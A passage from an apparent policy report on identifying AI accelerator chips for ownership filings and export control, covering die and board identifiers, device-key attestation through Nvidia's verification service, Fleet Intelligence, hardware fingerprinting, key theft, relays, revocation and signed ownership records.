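| ECID | Foundry or chip designer, at wafer test | Fuses in the die | A tester with a reader on the test pins, if the chip supports it | Not to a chosen value without rebuilding the circuit | Not by itself |
| Device key | Chip designer, during manufacture | Private key inside the GPU, public key in its certificate | Anyone with access to the running server can read the public key with software | No | Yes |
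| GPU UUID | Nvidia | Tied to the GPU, exact location unpublished | The operator, through the driver software | Immutable according to NVIDIA, but the server's software can misreport it | Not by itself |
| Board or module serial number | Nvidia | Label, and probably the infoROM | Anyone who can see the label, or the operator through software | The label easily, the stored copy perhaps | No |
| Baseboard serial number | Baseboard maker | Label, and usually a memory chip on the board | A technician with the server open, or often the management controller | Often, with service tools | No |
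| Server or tray serial number | Server maker | Label, and memory in the machine | Warehouse staff from the label, or the operator through software | Often, with service tools | No |
| Rack name or serial number | Operator or rack maker | Label and site records, plus the chassis in newer systems | Anyone on site, or the operator through software in newer systems | Yes | No |

A GPU could sign a message that contains its ECID or UUID. The proof would then depend on the device key, and the checker would also have to trust the firmware that wrote the identifier into the message.

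### What counts as one chip

The reseller's filing covers 64 chips whether the filer counts compute dies, packages or modules, because each H100 has one compute die in one package on one module. With newer products, the number of chips depends on which of these the filer counts.

Nvidia's B200 has two compute dies in one package. The dies come from different places on a wafer, or from different wafers, so each presumably has its own ECID, but the management library treats the package as one GPU with one UUID. If the reseller sold 64 B200s and filed by ECID, its list would have 128 entries. An importer that filed the same shipment by UUID would list 64, and an official comparing the two lists might conclude that half the shipment had disappeared.

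The ECIDs in such a package may also be hard to collect. Crouch (2016) warned that engineers have trouble reaching the test features of individual dies that are connected to each other inside a package. The IEEE (2019) standard defines test access for each die in a stacked chip, but a designer has to build that access in from the start.

The GB200 is a module with two Blackwell GPU packages, each containing two dies, and one Grace CPU, which runs ordinary programs and feeds data to the GPUs. It could count as one chip (the module), two (the GPUs), three (the GPUs and the CPU), four (the GPU dies) or five (the GPU dies and the CPU die). NVIDIA's warning that GPUs on the same board may share a serial number applies to products like this, so a filing that lists board serial numbers could have half as many entries as there are GPUs, even if the filer made no mistake.

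The eight-GPU baseboard has the opposite problem, because a manufacturer can sell it as one product even though its eight GPU modules can be removed. A filing that listed only the baseboard's serial number would record one item, and that number would still be correct if the buyer later replaced three of the modules. The baseboard also has switch chips, which move data between the GPUs, so a filer who counted every large chip would get more than eight.

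| What the filer counts | 64 H100s in eight-GPU servers | 64 B200s in eight-GPU servers | One GB200 rack with 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU compute dies | 64 | 128 | 144 |
| GPU packages | 64 | 64 | 72 |
| Modules that hold GPUs | 64 | 64 | 36 |
| Servers or compute trays | 8 | 8 | 18 |

Nvidia has counted its GPUs in two ways, by die and by package. In March 2025 it announced a Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, after the 144 dies in its 72 GPU packages. By January 2026 it was calling the rack the NVL72.

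For an ownership filing, "one chip" should mean one package with at least one accelerator die. A package is the smallest unit that a buyer can remove, resell and reuse. The two dies of a B200 cannot practically go to different owners, so a registry gains little by giving each die its own entry, although it could list both ECIDs under the package's entry. Under this definition, the GB200 module counts as two chips, and the Grace processor needs no entry. A MIG partition isn't a chip either, even if a customer rents it separately.

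The number of packages is a poor measure of computing power because a B200 can do more than twice the work of an H100 at the same numerical precision. A 16-chip limit would allow 16 B200s if it counted packages but only 8 if it counted dies. A limit on capacity should therefore use total processing performance or H100-equivalents, as US export rules and the draft treaty do.

### Why a filing would cite two identifiers

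Once the filing has one line per package, each package needs an identifier. This can be the board serial number or an identifier from the die itself, either the ECID or the fingerprint of the device key.

The board serial number is much more convenient than a fingerprint, which takes more preparation unless the manufacturer sends it with the goods. Server makers already use the serial number for warranties and repairs, and a clerk can scan it without special equipment. The filer can correct a copying mistake by looking at the label again.

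Another advantage of the serial number is that inspectors can read it when the machine is off. If customs officers in Malaysia open the reseller's eight crates, they can compare the server serial numbers with the paperwork, and if they open a server they may be able to check the modules too. To check the 64 fingerprints, they would need power, cooling and working software. Reading an ECID takes less equipment but still requires power and access to the pins. A dead GPU can't sign anything, so an inspector couldn't identify it from a filing that cited only fingerprints.

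The die-level identifiers last longer because the ECID and the device key stay with the die even if the package moves to another board. Smugglers want the silicon, and they lose little if they leave a board or a label behind.

Only the device key can prove a chip's identity. If the reseller's filing listed only board serial numbers, the buyer who swapped 20 of the 64 chips could label the replacements with the old numbers and install software that reported them. The inspector would then find 64 matches, where key fingerprints would give only 44.

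A filing that cites both the board's serial number and the chip's fingerprint can be used by customs officers at the port and inspectors in the data center. It also records which chip was on which board on a certain date. If an inspector later finds the right serial number with the wrong fingerprint, the board or its label is still there, but the chip is not the one in the filing. If the fingerprint is right and the serial number is wrong, the chip is there but on a different board or under a different label. If the filing cited only one identifier, the inspector would see either a complete match or a complete mismatch.

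A 29-character serial number and a 64-character fingerprint would add 93 characters to each accelerator's line, or about 6 kilobytes for 64 accelerators. Two GPUs that share a module would have the same serial number but different fingerprints, so the filing would still distinguish them.

The ECID is less suitable for a document that many people will handle. An outsider who collected enough ECIDs could estimate how many good dies Nvidia gets from each wafer and how many wafers it orders, figures that chip companies treat as secrets. The fingerprint identifies the chip without revealing any of this. The manufacturer could keep the ECID in its own records, next to the fingerprint, and disclose it when investigators have a chip that no longer works.

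To pair the two numbers on each line correctly, somebody has to read both from the same unit at the same time. The manufacturer can do this when it tests the finished module with the label in place and the power on, but a reseller can't do it with sealed boxes.

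## How an accelerator proves its identity

A filing with 64 key fingerprints is useful only as long as the chips can prove they hold the same 64 keys, perhaps years later and under another owner. The manufacturer has to give each chip a key and certify that key before the chip leaves the factory. A checker can then send the chip a nonce at any time and test the answer against the manufacturer's certificates.

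### Making and certifying the key

A manufacturer can give a chip its private key in two ways. Factory equipment can generate the key and write it into the chip's fuses, or the chip can generate the key itself from random noise in its circuits. In both cases the chip's signing circuit can use the key, but ordinary software can't read it. The second way is safer because the factory sees only the matching public key. With the first, a copy of the private key exists outside the chip for at least a moment, and anyone who keeps that copy can sign in the chip's name.

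*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes the identity in Nvidia's GPUs as "hardware-fused". This identity is part of Nvidia's confidential computing, a set of features that hide a customer's data from the company running the machine. According to the Vietnamese press report *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (CafeF), every Nvidia data-center GPU also gets a digital certificate during manufacture.

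To make that certificate, the manufacturer reads the public key from the chip, adds details such as the model, and signs the result. NVIDIA does this through a public-key infrastructure (PKI) called NVIDIA Device Identity Services. A PKI is the set of signing keys, certificates and policies that an organisation uses to certify other keys.

### From the root certificate to the chip

Manufacturers usually keep their master key, called the root key, offline. They use it only to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, which sign the certificates for individual chips. If the root key signed every chip's certificate directly, it would have to be in constant use on the production line, where a thief could reach it more easily. If an intermediate key leaks, the manufacturer can replace it without replacing the root key.

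On many chips, a small piece of permanent code runs at each start, measures the firmware that is about to run, and creates a second key pair, the boot key. The chip certifies the boot key with its lasting device key, then locks the device key until the next restart. The boot key then signs the attestations. Most of the firmware never has access to the device key, so a firmware bug is less likely to expose it.

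| Certificate | Who signs it | When | Could a filing cite its key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The manufacturer, with the root key itself | Once, before production | No, because all the manufacturer's chips share it |
| Intermediate | The manufacturer, with the root key | Once for a product line or factory | No, because many chips share it |
| Device | The manufacturer, with an intermediate key | Once for each chip, at manufacture | Yes |
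| Boot | The chip, with its device key | When the chip starts | No, because it can change |

A verifier needs to know only the root key in advance. It then checks four signatures in order:

root key → intermediate key → device key → boot key → attestation report

Each arrow stands for one signature. If all four are valid, the report came from a chip whose device key the manufacturer certified.

Because the boot key signs the report directly, a careless filer could easily hash it by mistake and enter the result as the chip's fingerprint. In some designs the boot key changes only when the firmware changes, and in others it changes at every start. If the reseller filed hashes of 64 boot keys and the buyer then updated the firmware, an inspector could find 64 mismatches even though nobody had moved a chip.

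Nvidia's GPUs appear to follow this layered pattern. Nvidia says they sign their measurements with "on-device certificates based on NVIDIA root of trust", but its overview doesn't describe each level of the certificate chain. A regulator that wants fingerprints should therefore have Nvidia specify which certificate contains the lasting key, and name that certificate in the filing instructions.

### What happens during a check

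An inspector checks one of the reseller's H100s as follows:

1. The inspector's laptop sends a nonce, and software on the server passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU collects its measurements, which are mostly hashes of the firmware and settings it is running.
3. The GPU signs the nonce and the measurements together and returns them with its certificates. This package is called the evidence.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and asks the manufacturer whether it has withdrawn any of the certificates.
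5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for that version of the firmware.
6. The verifier issues a token, a signed statement of the result.

Nvidia's own verifier is a cloud service called the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). It has checked H100s since its first general release, listed in Nvidia's July 2023 notes. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, write that it fetches the reference values from one Nvidia service and checks the certificates with another.

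The chip signs the evidence, and NRAS signs the token. An authority that keeps only the token has Nvidia's statement that a genuine chip answered. Keeping the evidence as well lets the authority check the chip's signature later with its own software. A government that doubts Nvidia, or expects to defend a case in court, has good reason to keep both.

Intel supports checking up to eight GPUs in one request, so an inspector could check the 64 accelerators in eight requests. Intel's design has two independent verifiers, but only NRAS checks the GPUs. Intel's verifier checks the protected environment on the server's main processor.

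The right chip can still fail a check. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents token fields that record whether the verifier could fetch the reference files and whether their versions matched. A GPU with an unusual driver could fail one of these checks while still producing a valid signature with the right key. A registry should therefore record the identity and firmware results separately. It should still consider the firmware result, because the firmware writes the message that the chip signs, and altered firmware might put false details in it.

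### What the token identifies

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) returns an overall token for the whole request and separate claims for each device. The format follows RFC 9711, an internet standard for attestation tokens. NRAS labels the results gpu-0, gpu-1 and so on, in the order it received the evidence. These labels can't identify a GPU in a filing, because the next request may list the GPUs in a different order.

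The claims for each GPU include the nonce, the hardware model and a universal entity ID (UEID). The standard requires a UEID to be unique worldwide and never to change for a given device. If Nvidia follows this requirement, the token carries a stable identifier that should survive a firmware update or a change of owner.

The UEID may not be the same string as the key fingerprint. If filings cite fingerprints, the inspector has to take the device certificate from the evidence and hash its public key. If filings cite UEIDs, the inspector can compare them directly with those in the tokens, but then relies on Nvidia to give each key the right UEID. A registry could record both identifiers when a chip is first enrolled, with little increase in the size of an entry.

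The token is less certain to include the board's serial number than the UEID, which identifies the GPU, so a regulator should not design a filing that relies on the token containing both. If the signed material lacks the serial number, an inspector can prove that a certain GPU is present and read a serial number from a label, but the chip's signature doesn't connect the two, so the connection has to come from an earlier record.

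If the signed material did contain the serial number, inspectors could check older filings that list only that number. But the GPU would have to read the number from memory on the board, which someone may be able to rewrite. Its signature would show that the GPU read that number from its board on the day of the check, but not that the factory put it there. Whether or not the signed material contains the serial number, the filing still needs an identifier that belongs to the GPU itself.

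The switch chips on a baseboard might supply some of the missing context. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes a UEID for each switch and an optional list of identifiers, called PDIs, for its connections to GPUs. The GPU management library uses the same abbreviation for a number unique to each GPU, but expands it differently. If these are the same numbers, a signed switch report could show which GPUs share a baseboard. An inspector could then detect a GPU that answered the check but wasn't connected to the switches being inspected.

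Cloud companies also repackage these results for their customers. Alibaba Cloud includes the switch's UEID in its attestation token. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that combines the results for a protected virtual machine and the Nvidia GPUs attached to it in Microsoft's cloud. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that the operator can move between servers, so a combined result could link a GPU to a customer's workload more easily than to a rack.

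### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built these checks into Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-center GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent streams readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and says that the agent doesn't change anything on the server.

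For attestation, the agent gets signed evidence from the GPU and sends it to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks. The operator can also download a report on the whole fleet.

A pass means only that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is in order, so the buyer's 20 replacements would pass too. To find them, an inspector would need the identifier of each GPU that passed. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The audit report would help with a filing only if it included an identifier that the filing also lists.

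The daily schedule could show an auditor when something changed. If the buyer sold 20 GPUs in the second month, those 20 would stop answering, and any replacements would appear as new devices once the buyer enrolled them. On the first day, the missing answers would look the same as a power failure or a repair. If the 20 were still not answering after several weeks, the buyer would have to explain where they had gone.

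However, the 64 H100s in the example would not get this protection. Fleet Intelligence monitors the H100 and other Hopper GPUs but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The H100 does support attestation, and NRAS has been checking it for years, so an inspector could send the evidence directly to NRAS. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported before the launch that Blackwell had expanded attestation features and that Nvidia was looking for ways to support Hopper and the even older Ampere generation.

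Monitoring without attestation can still reveal diverted chips. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, although US rules bar their export to China. Tom's Hardware reported that Lava identified them through an Nvidia monitoring tool whose readings are often visible from outside a data center. Lava could not establish where the machines were, and the individual GPUs did not sign the readings. The readings were a good lead for investigators, but an operator could hide GPUs by switching off the tool or changing its output.

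### The requirement for foreign cloud providers

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out accelerators. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to install the tool if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

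Nvidia's announcement of the requirement gave no start date or list of chip models, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for operators that fail to comply. If the requirement covers Hopper, operators of Hopper machines will install the agent even though it can't attest those machines. The requirement presumably wouldn't cover an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS doesn't require a license for sales to such subsidiaries either, so neither policy would give an auditor daily proof of which chips they hold.

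Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, though nobody outside the company has checked the number. That is a small share of the GPUs in use. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that there were "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries". If that means at least 20 million, the tool covers about 0.5 percent of them, and the share is the same using the estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world.

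Neither denominator is a good match. Nvidia's phrase is imprecise and may include GPUs that nobody uses for AI, while the estimate of frontier chips includes other manufacturers' chips. If any of the 100,000 are Hopper GPUs, the share that Fleet Intelligence can attest is even lower. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than four times the number that Nvidia says the tool covers.

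Operators also chose whether to enrol until the November announcement, and those with nothing to hide had less reason to refuse, so the enrolled GPUs are not a random sample. The new requirement covers some riskier buyers, but the operator still installs the agent. Unless somebody compares the enrolled GPUs with those Nvidia's partners delivered, an operator could enrol most of a shipment and leave out the GPUs it meant to sell.

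### Other makers' chips

A complete registry would have to include the many accelerators that come from companies other than Nvidia. Google designs its own AI chips and already tracks their locations in its data centers for security, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Google did not comment. This tracking gives a regulator no evidence to check unless Google shares the records or lets outsiders query the chips.

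AMD's lookup service can't replace attestation, because the chip itself doesn't respond to a nonce. A regulator would need to find out whether an AMD GPU has a lasting key of its own and whether outsiders can verify its signature.

It is unclear whether Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers offer foreign verifiers anything comparable. US export filings mostly don't need Chinese chips to prove their identity, because those filings concern chips that leave American control. An international registry would need them to, because a country might meet its limit on Nvidia GPUs while adding domestic accelerators that nobody outside could identify. Alibaba Cloud's tokens do not fill this gap, because the switches they identify are Nvidia's.

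### Identities drawn from manufacturing variation

No two chips of the same model are physically identical. Tiny differences in the silicon make some circuits slightly faster than others, and software can measure the resulting pattern. Researchers call this pattern a hardware fingerprint, which is unrelated to the key fingerprint.

The method began as a threat to privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) described how a website could tell apart computers with identical hardware and software by measuring small speed differences among the execution units in their GPUs. Earlier browser tracking relied on differences in hardware model or software settings, so it couldn't distinguish such computers.

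Tee and Happel (2026) adapted the idea to AI accelerators in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their program makes the GPU's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter. The values each block receives show the order in which the blocks reached the counter, and this order varies between GPUs. The program repeats the race many times and combines the results into one fingerprint.

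A single fixed fingerprint would be as easy to record and repeat as a serial number. Tee and Happel avoid this by starting each run from a seed, a random number that determines which threads take part in the race and how long they wait. Each seed gives a different fingerprint on the same GPU. Before sale, the manufacturer would record every GPU's fingerprints for many secret seeds. A checker would later send the GPU an unused seed and compare the resulting fingerprint with the record.

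The test used 24 rented H200s and two seeds, with ten runs per seed on each GPU, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the factory record and the other two as later checks. The program matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 97.3 to 99.5 percent). When it used the better match from two runs, it was right every time (98.5 to 100 percent).

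These results are encouraging for a first test, but a registry would need much lower error rates. At 98.8 percent accuracy, an inspector would misidentify about one GPU among 64. The lower end of the interval for paired runs is consistent with about the same error rate. The 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs that the program could confuse, while the world's 20.2 million frontier chips form about 200 trillion.

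The test was also easier than an inspection because all 24 GPUs were already on record and the program only had to pick the closest match among them. A GPU missing from the record would also have a closest match, so to detect the 20 replacements in the buyer's racks, an inspector would need a cut-off beyond which even the closest match counted as a failure. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same GPU were usually close together but occasionally varied widely. A strict cut-off would therefore reject some original GPUs, while a loose one could accept replacements.

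It is also not known whether a fingerprint taken at the factory would still match after the GPU had been shipped overseas and spent three years in a hot server room. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycles and temperature among the conditions that still need testing. Alpay and Alpay used a different program, which measures how long each processing block takes to reach parts of the memory. On a heavily loaded GPU, the pattern barely changed over six hours, but that is a small part of an accelerator's life.

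Alpay and Alpay's program also distinguished two GPUs with 100 percent accuracy. However, the GPUs were different products, with 170 and 188 processing blocks, so counting the blocks would have worked as well. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this result doesn't show that their method can distinguish two chips of the same model, and they cite earlier work for that claim. Their results are better evidence that software can recognise a chip's model. On a B200, for example, memory on the far die took 30 clock cycles longer to reach than memory on the near die. A customer could use such a test to check, without Nvidia's help, that a cloud company had supplied the model it billed for.

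Fingerprinting would also take time at the factory. Each run on an H200 took about 2.9 seconds, so eight runs for one seed take about 23 seconds. To provide enough seeds for monthly checks over five years, the manufacturer would have to spend about 23 minutes on each GPU before selling it. Daily checks would require nearly 12 hours. For now, hardware fingerprints are more plausible as a second test for suspicious chips than as the identifier in every filing.

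### Stolen keys and relayed answers

Tee and Happel looked for an alternative to device keys because a well-equipped opponent with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They note that Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks, citing the company's own documentation. That design made sense for its original purpose, which was to protect a customer's data held by a cloud company with a reputation to lose. In an ownership dispute, however, the party with physical access may be the one under suspicion.

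Signatures made with a stolen device key are mathematically valid, so a verifier could not detect the theft from a single answer. Because each chip has its own key, one stolen key would compromise only that chip's entry. A leaked intermediate key would be far worse, because its holder could certify any number of chips that never existed.

An opponent can also relay answers from a genuine chip somewhere else, without extracting its key. In the 64-chip case, the 20 GPUs that the buyer sold abroad still hold their keys. If their new owners cooperated, the inspector might receive 64 valid signatures even though only 44 of the chips were in the building. The attestation would prove that all 64 chips exist and work, but not that they are in the racks.

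An inspector on site can reduce this risk by controlling the server's network connection during the check. A remote verifier can time the answer, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. According to Voltgrid News, this method can locate a chip only to within about 20 miles at best, so it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centers. Fingerprinting makes the timing harder because the length of the run can vary. If a 2.9-second run varied by even 1 percent, the 29 milliseconds of uncertainty would correspond to about 2,900 kilometres of cable each way.

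Alpay and Alpay argue that a hardware fingerprint can help against relays, since a substitute GPU at the approved site would not reproduce the enrolled GPU's pattern. This works only if the opponent can't simulate the pattern or replay a recording of it. Tee and Happel leave open whether the pattern can be simulated, and suggest developing several fingerprinting programs so that an opponent who defeated one could still be caught by the others.

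### Revocation

When a manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate, declaring that verifiers should no longer accept it. NRAS queries Nvidia's certificate-status service during each check, so a GPU whose certificate has been revoked should fail its next check. An inspector without an internet connection would have to carry a recent list of revoked certificates and would miss any that Nvidia revoked after the list was made.

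Revocation does not stop relays, because the key in a relay is still in the right chip. If a key is stolen, revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft. One sign of theft would be a key being used in two distant places within the same hour, but a verifier would notice this only if both uses appeared in the same records.

Revoking a chip's key largely hurts whoever owns the chip at the time. If a website loses its key, its owner can create another and get a new certificate within minutes. A GPU with a key in its fuses may have no spare. After revocation it would still run AI models, but it could no longer prove its identity, and the owner might be unable to sell it lawfully if the buyer's filing required an attestation. An accelerator costs perhaps $30,000, so this would be a serious loss for an owner who bought the chip second-hand and had nothing to do with the key's theft.

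Revoking an intermediate certificate would cause the same loss for every chip below it. If one intermediate key had certified 50,000 GPUs, revoking it outright would invalidate 50,000 genuine identities to exclude an unknown number of false ones. The manufacturer could avoid some of this damage if it had kept a list of the device keys it certified before the leak. Verifiers could then keep accepting the listed keys and reject the rest.

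A registry should mark an affected chip as unverified rather than delete its record, since the hardware still exists and has an owner. Someone would then have to identify the chip again, by reading its ECID where possible or by comparing its hardware fingerprint with one taken before the theft. If the manufacturer had recorded neither, the owner would have only invoices and a board serial number to identify it by.

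## Writing the device key into ownership records

A binding record links a chip's key fingerprint to its other identifiers and its current owner, and each sale adds another record to the chip's history. If the manufacturer revokes the key, the owner has to rely on the other identifiers, which must have been recorded while the key was still valid. Nobody appears to have standardised such a record for accelerators, so the version here is an illustration that takes most of its parts from schemes for other hardware.

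### The fields of a binding record

| Field | What it is for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Key fingerprint | Lets the chip prove that the record is about that chip | Any relabelled chip of the same model fits the record |
| Hash of the ECID | Identifies the chip if its key is stolen or stops working | The record loses its tie to the silicon along with the key |
| Board serial number | Matches the record to hardware that is switched off | Customs officers and warehouse staff can't use the record |
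| Model | Gives the chip's computing power | The registry can count chips but can't add up capacity |
| Owner | Names the responsible company and gives its public key | Nobody answers for the chip |
| Date of transfer | Shows who owned the chip on a given day | Investigators who know when a chip vanished can't tell who owned it then |
| Hash of the previous record | Joins the records into one history | A seller can leave out an awkward earlier owner |
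| Signatures of seller and buyer | Show that one gave up the chip and the other accepted it | Either company can invent a sale |

An ordinary hash would not keep the ECID secret. The 25-bit format in the earlier example allows only about 33.5 million ECIDs, and a competitor could hash all of them on a laptop in under a minute to find the match. The manufacturer can prevent this by joining a long random number, called a salt, to each ECID before hashing it, and keeping the salts in its own files. If investigators later find a chip whose key no longer works, they can read the ECID from the test pins (where the chip allows it), get the salt from the manufacturer, and check whether the two together produce the hash in the record.

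Each record contains a hash of the whole previous record, including its signatures. Suppose an H100 has passed from Nvidia to a server maker, then to the reseller and then to the buyer, and the reseller wants to pretend it got the chip from somebody else. If the reseller alters the record of its own purchase, that record's hash will no longer match the one in the next record, which the buyer has signed. To hide the change, the reseller would have to persuade the buyer to sign again.

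The link doesn't stop the reseller from recording two sales of the same chip. The reseller could sign one record that transfers the chip to the buyer and another that transfers it to a company abroad, both linked to the same earlier record. Each history would look complete to anyone who saw only one of them, so somebody has to collect the records and look for any that have two successors.

Both companies have to sign a transfer. Otherwise, a seller that had lost 20 chips could assign them to a stranger, or a buyer could claim any chip by citing its fingerprint. Dixon, Cui and Guin propose the same rule for ordinary chips in *Blockchain-based Framework for Securing Integrated Circuits in the Supply Chain*. Ownership passes only after a transfer entry and a separate confirmation, and they intend this to catch honest mistakes as well as fraud.

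Companies therefore need signing keys too. A registry would check each company's identity when the company opened an account and record its public key. A large cloud company would not want a copy of its main key in every warehouse. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026), a standard for bringing newly bought devices under their owner's control, lets the owner sign certificates for its local sites instead. The head office keeps the main key for purchases, and each site uses a more limited key to take charge of the devices it installs.

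A record with all these fields takes up about half a kilobyte. Five records for each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would come to about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

### One accelerator from test to scrap

The H100's history starts at the factory with enrolment, when Nvidia first enters the chip's identifiers in the database. Once the package has a key, test equipment reads the public key and the ECID from the same unit. Nvidia writes and signs a record that names Nvidia as the owner and has no link to an earlier record. The chip should also sign the record, to show that this unit holds the matching private key. FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) recommends a similar step, in which the device generates its own key pair and signs its certificate request.

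Nvidia already does something comparable for the switch trays in its racks. It says a provisioning facility certifies the attestation key that comes with each tray. If the test software pairs one chip's key with its neighbour's ECID, every later record repeats the error, which can go unnoticed for years because nobody has a reason to check the pairing until the key fails.

A contract manufacturer then mounts the package on a module and gives the module a serial number. When the finished module powers up for testing, the test station reads the serial number and has the chip sign a nonce. The station writes a second record that adds the serial number, and signs it with a key that Nvidia has authorised for that production line. Nvidia still owns the chip, so no buyer has to sign.

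The first sale of most H100s is from Nvidia to a server maker, which receives them on baseboards of eight modules and builds them into servers. Nvidia writes and signs the transfer record for this sale, and the server maker confirms it.

The server maker installs the baseboard and assigns the machine its own serial number. This changes neither the chip nor its owner, so the binding record can stay as it is. The server maker should sign a separate parts list that connects the server's serial number to the fingerprints of the eight chips inside. A reseller can then scan the label on a box to look up the chips inside. In the 64-chip case, the reseller could scan eight labels to get every fingerprint it needs for its filing without opening a crate.

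At each sale, from server maker to reseller and from reseller to buyer, the current owner writes and signs the record and the next owner confirms it. This uses only the companies' keys, so the machines can stay switched off. FDO works the same way, since a boxed device may be sold several times before anyone powers it on. The *Reseller Enablement Guide* for Secure Device Onboard, the Intel project from which FDO grew, describes the reseller's steps. The reseller creates a key pair, gives its suppliers the public key (once, or with each order), collects its customers' public keys and signs each device's document over to the customer.

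The buyer's confirmation is more reliable if the buyer first installs the servers and has the chips prove they hold the listed keys. If the reseller had copied the wrong list or shipped the wrong units, the buyer would find out within days. A registry could give buyers 30 days from delivery to confirm, and treat the reseller as the owner until they do. This would give the reseller good reason to press late buyers to confirm.

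Some ownership changes need a record even though the chips stay in place, as when a cloud company signs its chips over to a finance company in a sale and leaseback. In other cases, the seller can't or won't sign. A bankrupt company may have nobody left with access to its key, and a company in a dispute over seized collateral may refuse. The registry would need the power to write these transfers itself, citing a court order or a liquidator's papers, and should mark them clearly, because an official who can write them can reassign any chip in the database.

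After the H100 is destroyed, its last owner files a final record that names no new owner. A recycler or inspector who watched the destruction signs where a buyer normally would. The registry keeps the record, and if the chip's key is later used to sign a nonce, either the chip survived or someone copied the key.

### A filing that contains the chip's own proof

A company could attach ordinary attestation evidence to a filing, but nothing would tie the two together. Evidence that a chip produced for a customer's security check in March could accompany an ownership claim in June. The filer can prevent this by making the nonce depend on the filing:

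nonce = SHA-256(filing text ‖ R)

Here R is a 32-byte random number from the regulator, ‖ joins two values end to end, and SHA-256 is a common hash function. No published proposal for chip registries appears to work this way, so the procedure below is an illustration.

1. The regulator sends the buyer R and notes the time.
2. The buyer reads the public certificates of its 64 GPUs and lists their fingerprints in the filing.
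3. The buyer's software joins the finished text to R and hashes the result to get the nonce.
4. Each GPU signs an attestation report that contains the nonce.
5. The buyer submits the text, R and the 64 reports.
6. The regulator repeats the hash, compares it with the nonce in each report, checks the signatures, and looks for each fingerprint in the text.

If somebody later changes the buyer's name or one digit of the quantity, the text's hash changes and no longer matches any of the 64 reports. Even removing a stray space would have this effect, so the regulator has to keep the file exactly as it arrived.

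The random number also dates the signatures. If the regulator issues R at 9:00 on 1 March and receives the filing at 17:00 on 3 March, the GPUs must have signed between those times, because nobody could have calculated the nonce earlier.

Nvidia's current tools accept a nonce from the caller. Nvidia's *Command Reference* lists a `--nonce` option for the command that collects evidence, and programmers can also use an Nvidia function to create a nonce from a hexadecimal string. Intel describes the nonce for Nvidia GPUs as 32 bytes long, the length of a SHA-256 hash. The buyer can save the evidence to a file, and Nvidia's *Introduction* to the command-line tool covers checking it offline, so the regulator doesn't need a connection to the data center.

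According to NVIDIA, the verifier's results include a field showing whether the nonce in the report matches the one supplied. A regulator should compare the report's nonce with the hash it has calculated, rather than accept a "true" in that field from the buyer, who could have supplied any nonce.

The closest existing procedure is for issuing certificates. IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), a draft standard, has a device request a nonce from a certificate authority, produce attestation evidence with it, and return the evidence inside its certificate request, so the authority can tell that the evidence is recent. The nonce isn't a hash of the request, so a regulator that adopted the draft for filings would have to add the hashing step.

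In the 64-chip case, this procedure could settle whether the 20 unmatched chips were the reseller's mistake. If the buyer's confirmation had included proofs from all 64 original chips, the buyer could not blame the reseller for the mismatch, because the proofs would show that the original chips had responded to the buyer before the replacements appeared.

An attestation report does not show that the buyer owns the chips. NVIDIA provides instructions for attesting the GPUs attached to a confidential virtual machine, which the user is often renting. Someone could therefore rent eight GPUs for an hour, collect a valid report for each and file as the owner of the GPUs.

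A false claimant might not need to rent the accelerators. It could pose as a customer doing a security check and send the real owner a nonce that is secretly the hash of an ownership filing. The hash looks like any other random number, so the owner would have no reason to refuse, and the claimant could attach the signed reply to its filing. FDO reduces this kind of confusion by including a label for each signature's purpose in the signed data, but a 32-byte nonce alone has no such label. The registry protects against both the tenant and the false customer by requiring the previous owner's signature on the transfer, which neither can produce.

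### What existing schemes sign

FDO has the most useful model for transfers. At the factory, the device stores a hash of the first owner's public key. To sell the device, an owner signs the buyer's public key and adds the signed key as an entry in a document called an ownership voucher. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so the entries form a chain much like the binding records. When the last buyer switches the device on, the device verifies the signatures from the stored hash to the buyer's key, then has the buyer sign a nonce to prove possession of the matching private key.

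The manufacturer takes no part in later sales. After installation, the device gives its owner what is needed to create a new voucher, which the owner can sign over to the next company. An owner can switch this function off, and some devices don't support resale.

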